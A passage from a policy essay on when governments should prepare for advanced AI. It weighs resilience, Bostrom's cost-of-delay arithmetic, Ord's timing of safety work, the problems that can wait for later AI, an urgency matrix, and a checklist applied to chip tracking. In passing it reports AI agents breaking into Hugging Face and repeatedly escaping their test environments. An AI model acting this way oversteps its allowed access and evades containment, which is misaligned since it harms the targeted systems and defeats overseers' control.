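Winter and Bullock weaken their case when they write that virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds "even marginally" will be cost-justified. That reasoning would justify a halt as easily as a testing office. They also call the burden on companies negligible, but mandatory testing could delay a release, which would matter to a company. The more serious objection is that a government may build the capacity and never use it. An office of excellent evaluators doesn't help if the minister ignores their report, or if the report arrives after the latest start date.

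### Resilience, and the price of delay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view that AI is an emergency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools even when the tools improve quickly. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that stopping the spread of AI would require intrusive controls and leave the world dependent on a few companies whose failure could affect everyone.

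The main advantage of resilience is that no one has to estimate a date. Better software updates and stricter checks on DNA orders are useful if AI progresses slowly, and remain useful after it is too late to restrain a model. The Census Bureau's finding that a small share of American businesses use AI also supports the claim that adoption is slow.

But an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using a model that no customer had. Resilience also takes time to build, and it can't make up for every kind of harm. In the example, suppose that spending 3 on resilience cuts the cost of the harm from 100 to 60. For an unprepared government, this lowers the expected cost of waiting from 12.8 to 11, including the spending. For a government that has already raised q to 0.9, it raises the total from 5.8 to 8. Resilience is therefore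 most valuable where governments are unlikely to act in time, which may be the case for open-weight models, and it has no value if the harm can't be absorbed at all.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a harm from delay that the other positions mostly ignore. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ageing. If superintelligence could cure ageing, every year of delay would mean the deaths of people it could have saved. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting.

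A simplified version shows how the trade-off works. Let P be the chance that building superintelligence now ends in catastrophe, and d the chance that a given person dies of something else within a year. For that person, waiting a year is worthwhile only if safety research lowers P during the year by more than roughly:

d × (1 − P)

If the risk from advanced AI is 20% and a person's chance of dying within the year is 0.8%, close to the world's death rate, the risk has to fall by about 0.6 percentage points a year for waiting to be worthwhile. For an old person with a 5% chance of dying within the year, it has to fall by about 4 points. If research is lowering the risk by 2 points a year, most people should want to wait, but the old person shouldn't. Once research stops lowering the risk, no one in this calculation gains from further delay.

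This is a good argument against a pause that nobody uses to improve safety. It is a much weaker argument for speed, because it leaves out people who haven't been born. If their lives count, a catastrophe would be vastly worse than a year's deaths, and much smaller reductions in risk would justify waiting. The argument also assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing fairly soon, and that less dangerous AI couldn't deliver most of the same medicine.

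Bostrom finds that, for many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Barnett would consider that the worst time to pause, because the dangerous model would already exist and governments would have to guard every copy. Who is right depends largely on whether a developer can hold such a model securely for months. OpenAI repeatedly had difficulty keeping its agents inside their test environments during 2026, which favours Barnett on this point.

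### What to do first

People who agree on preparing still have to decide what to work on first. Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives one reason to leave work until later and several to start early. The reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help, so someone who spends ten years on a safety technique may find that AI developed differently and the technique is useless. He thinks specific research done decades early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later.

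Other work is more valuable when people do it early. Changing direction helps more before anyone has gone far the wrong way. Training benefits people for the rest of their careers. Recruiting people early gives them time to recruit others, and Ord thinks an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end won't speed it up much. Ord is least sure how much this last reason matters.

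Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on strategy, skills and growth, and leave most of the specific research for later. That advice relied on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. If the number of people working on a problem grows by 20% a year, it is 95 times as large after 25 years but only 1.7 times as large after three. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there is almost no time for growth to make a difference, and the specific work should already be under way. Ord's advice still looks sound if the experts who expect AGI around 2050 are right.

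People don't have to plan all their work around one of these dates. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world should shape the mix of work people do collectively. One group can build monitoring devices that would be useful within two years while another trains specialists who won't be ready for ten.

### What can people leave to later AI?

Some people think most of this effort is unnecessary because AI will do it better. They argue that if superintelligence turns against people, other preparations won't matter, and if it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems but not for others.

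| Problem | Can it wait for later AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | AI may soon do far more of this work |
| Governing nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, so a few experts are enough for now |
| People using AI to seize power | No | Less advanced AI may be enough, and the winners would control what comes next |
| AI that distorts public debate | No | It may arrive before AI that can help govern it |
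| Rules for autonomous weapons and outer space | No | Governments are setting precedents that may last for decades |
| Treaties, new institutions and training officials | No | These take people years, however good the advice |

Seizure of power is the most convincing case. A superintelligent adviser can't restore a democracy if it works for the people who overthrew it. The point about precedents is less certain, because countries might abandon old rules once the balance of power has changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the main space treaty has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged, but few countries could do much in space during that time.

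Leaving a problem to later AI is a form of waiting, so the same arithmetic applies. If there is a 70% chance that trustworthy AI arrives before the problem does, and a 70% chance that officials then use it properly, q is 0.49, below the break-even point in the original example. Preparation can raise both chances. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that civil servants in sensitive areas often can't easily use the best models, and suggest changing procurement rules and training staff in advance. They also suggest agreeing beforehand on a sign that the rapid phase has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

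### Ranking dangers by urgency

A government with a limited budget also has to compare dangers. The World Internet Conference report sorts them by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often the harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how many people the harm affects, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

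| | Limited and correctable | Widespread or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Respond quickly and share reports | Test before deployment and keep the ability to shut the system down |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review | Monitor for years and adjust early |

This is more practical than the emergency formula from climate science because officials can use it without putting a number on the probability of disaster. One kind of risk can also appear in several boxes. Fraud against a single customer and an attack on a national payment system are both misuse, but they need different responses.

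Its weakness is that it considers how long people have to intervene but doesn't compare this with how long the intervention takes. The report cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. They did better in practice, but once the researchers removed the tutor, they scored about 17% lower in the exam than students who had never used it. A gradual loss of skills like this would probably go in the bottom right-hand box, where the advice is to monitor and adjust. But if rebuilding the skills takes fifteen years and the country has twenty before it depends on them, it has only five years to start.

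Judging urgency by frequency can also make a danger that has never caused harm look less urgent than daily fraud, even if governments have only months left to prevent it. The report partly corrects for this by recommending special caution about work that could lead to superintelligence. Officials who use the method should still compare the lead time with the time left before they class anything as less urgent.

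### Questions for judging a proposal

The questions below are ordered so that an unfavourable answer to an early one can rule out a proposal before anyone spends time on the rest. The example is chip tracking. In Barnett's version, governments find out where existing AI chips are, manufacturers build location checks into new ones, and small buyers rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips.

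1. **Which harm would it prevent, and when does that harm become unavoidable?** Chip tracking could help governments to find secret training of a dangerous model. It does nothing about models that people have already released. It stops being enough when a hidden group can train such a model with the chips that governments have missed, and cheaper training brings that date closer every year.

2. **Could it work before then?** A register of large data centres could start soon, because most AI computing power is in relatively few places. Location checks would take longer and would cover only new chips. Every year of delay adds another year's production to the chips without them.

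3. **What would people learn by waiting?** Waiting might reveal more about how dangerous AI is, but it would make the chips harder to find, since smugglers don't keep public records. Tracking also produces information of its own, because the number of missing chips helps to show how realistic a treaty is.

4. **What does it cost if the danger isn't real, and can anyone undo it?** A register costs some staff time, and a government can close it. Location checks are riskier. Barnett wants chips that won't work unless they can prove where they are, so a fault could disable a hospital's computers, and foreign buyers might turn to another supplier. Restricting sales to small buyers would make universities and small companies depend on a few cloud providers, and that dependence could outlast the rule.

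5. **How much does it improve the chance of acting in time?** In the original example, a measure that costs 0.5 pays for itself if it raises q by about three percentage points. A chip register could plausibly do that, but only if a government is willing to use it. Knowing where the chips are doesn't stop anyone from training a model.

6. **Who gains power from it?** Barnett wants to keep chip production concentrated because a few factories are easier to watch. MacAskill and Moorhouse want essential parts of the supply chain spread across several democracies, so that no single government can control AI. A small number of factories in different countries would go some way towards both aims. A location system that only one government could switch off would not.

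7. **What would make the government stop, or go further?** If sixteen chips become enough to train a dangerous model, a register of large data centres has lost most of its purpose and should lapse. If inspectors find large hidden clusters, the government has a reason to make location checks compulsory. Lawmakers should write down both conditions at the start, while nobody yet has a job that depends on the answer.

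Given these answers, governments should start the register now. They should also pay for location checks and let independent experts try to defeat the checks before requiring them in every chip. The case for restricting sales to small buyers is much weaker, and those restrictions can wait until the register shows how many chips go missing through such sales.
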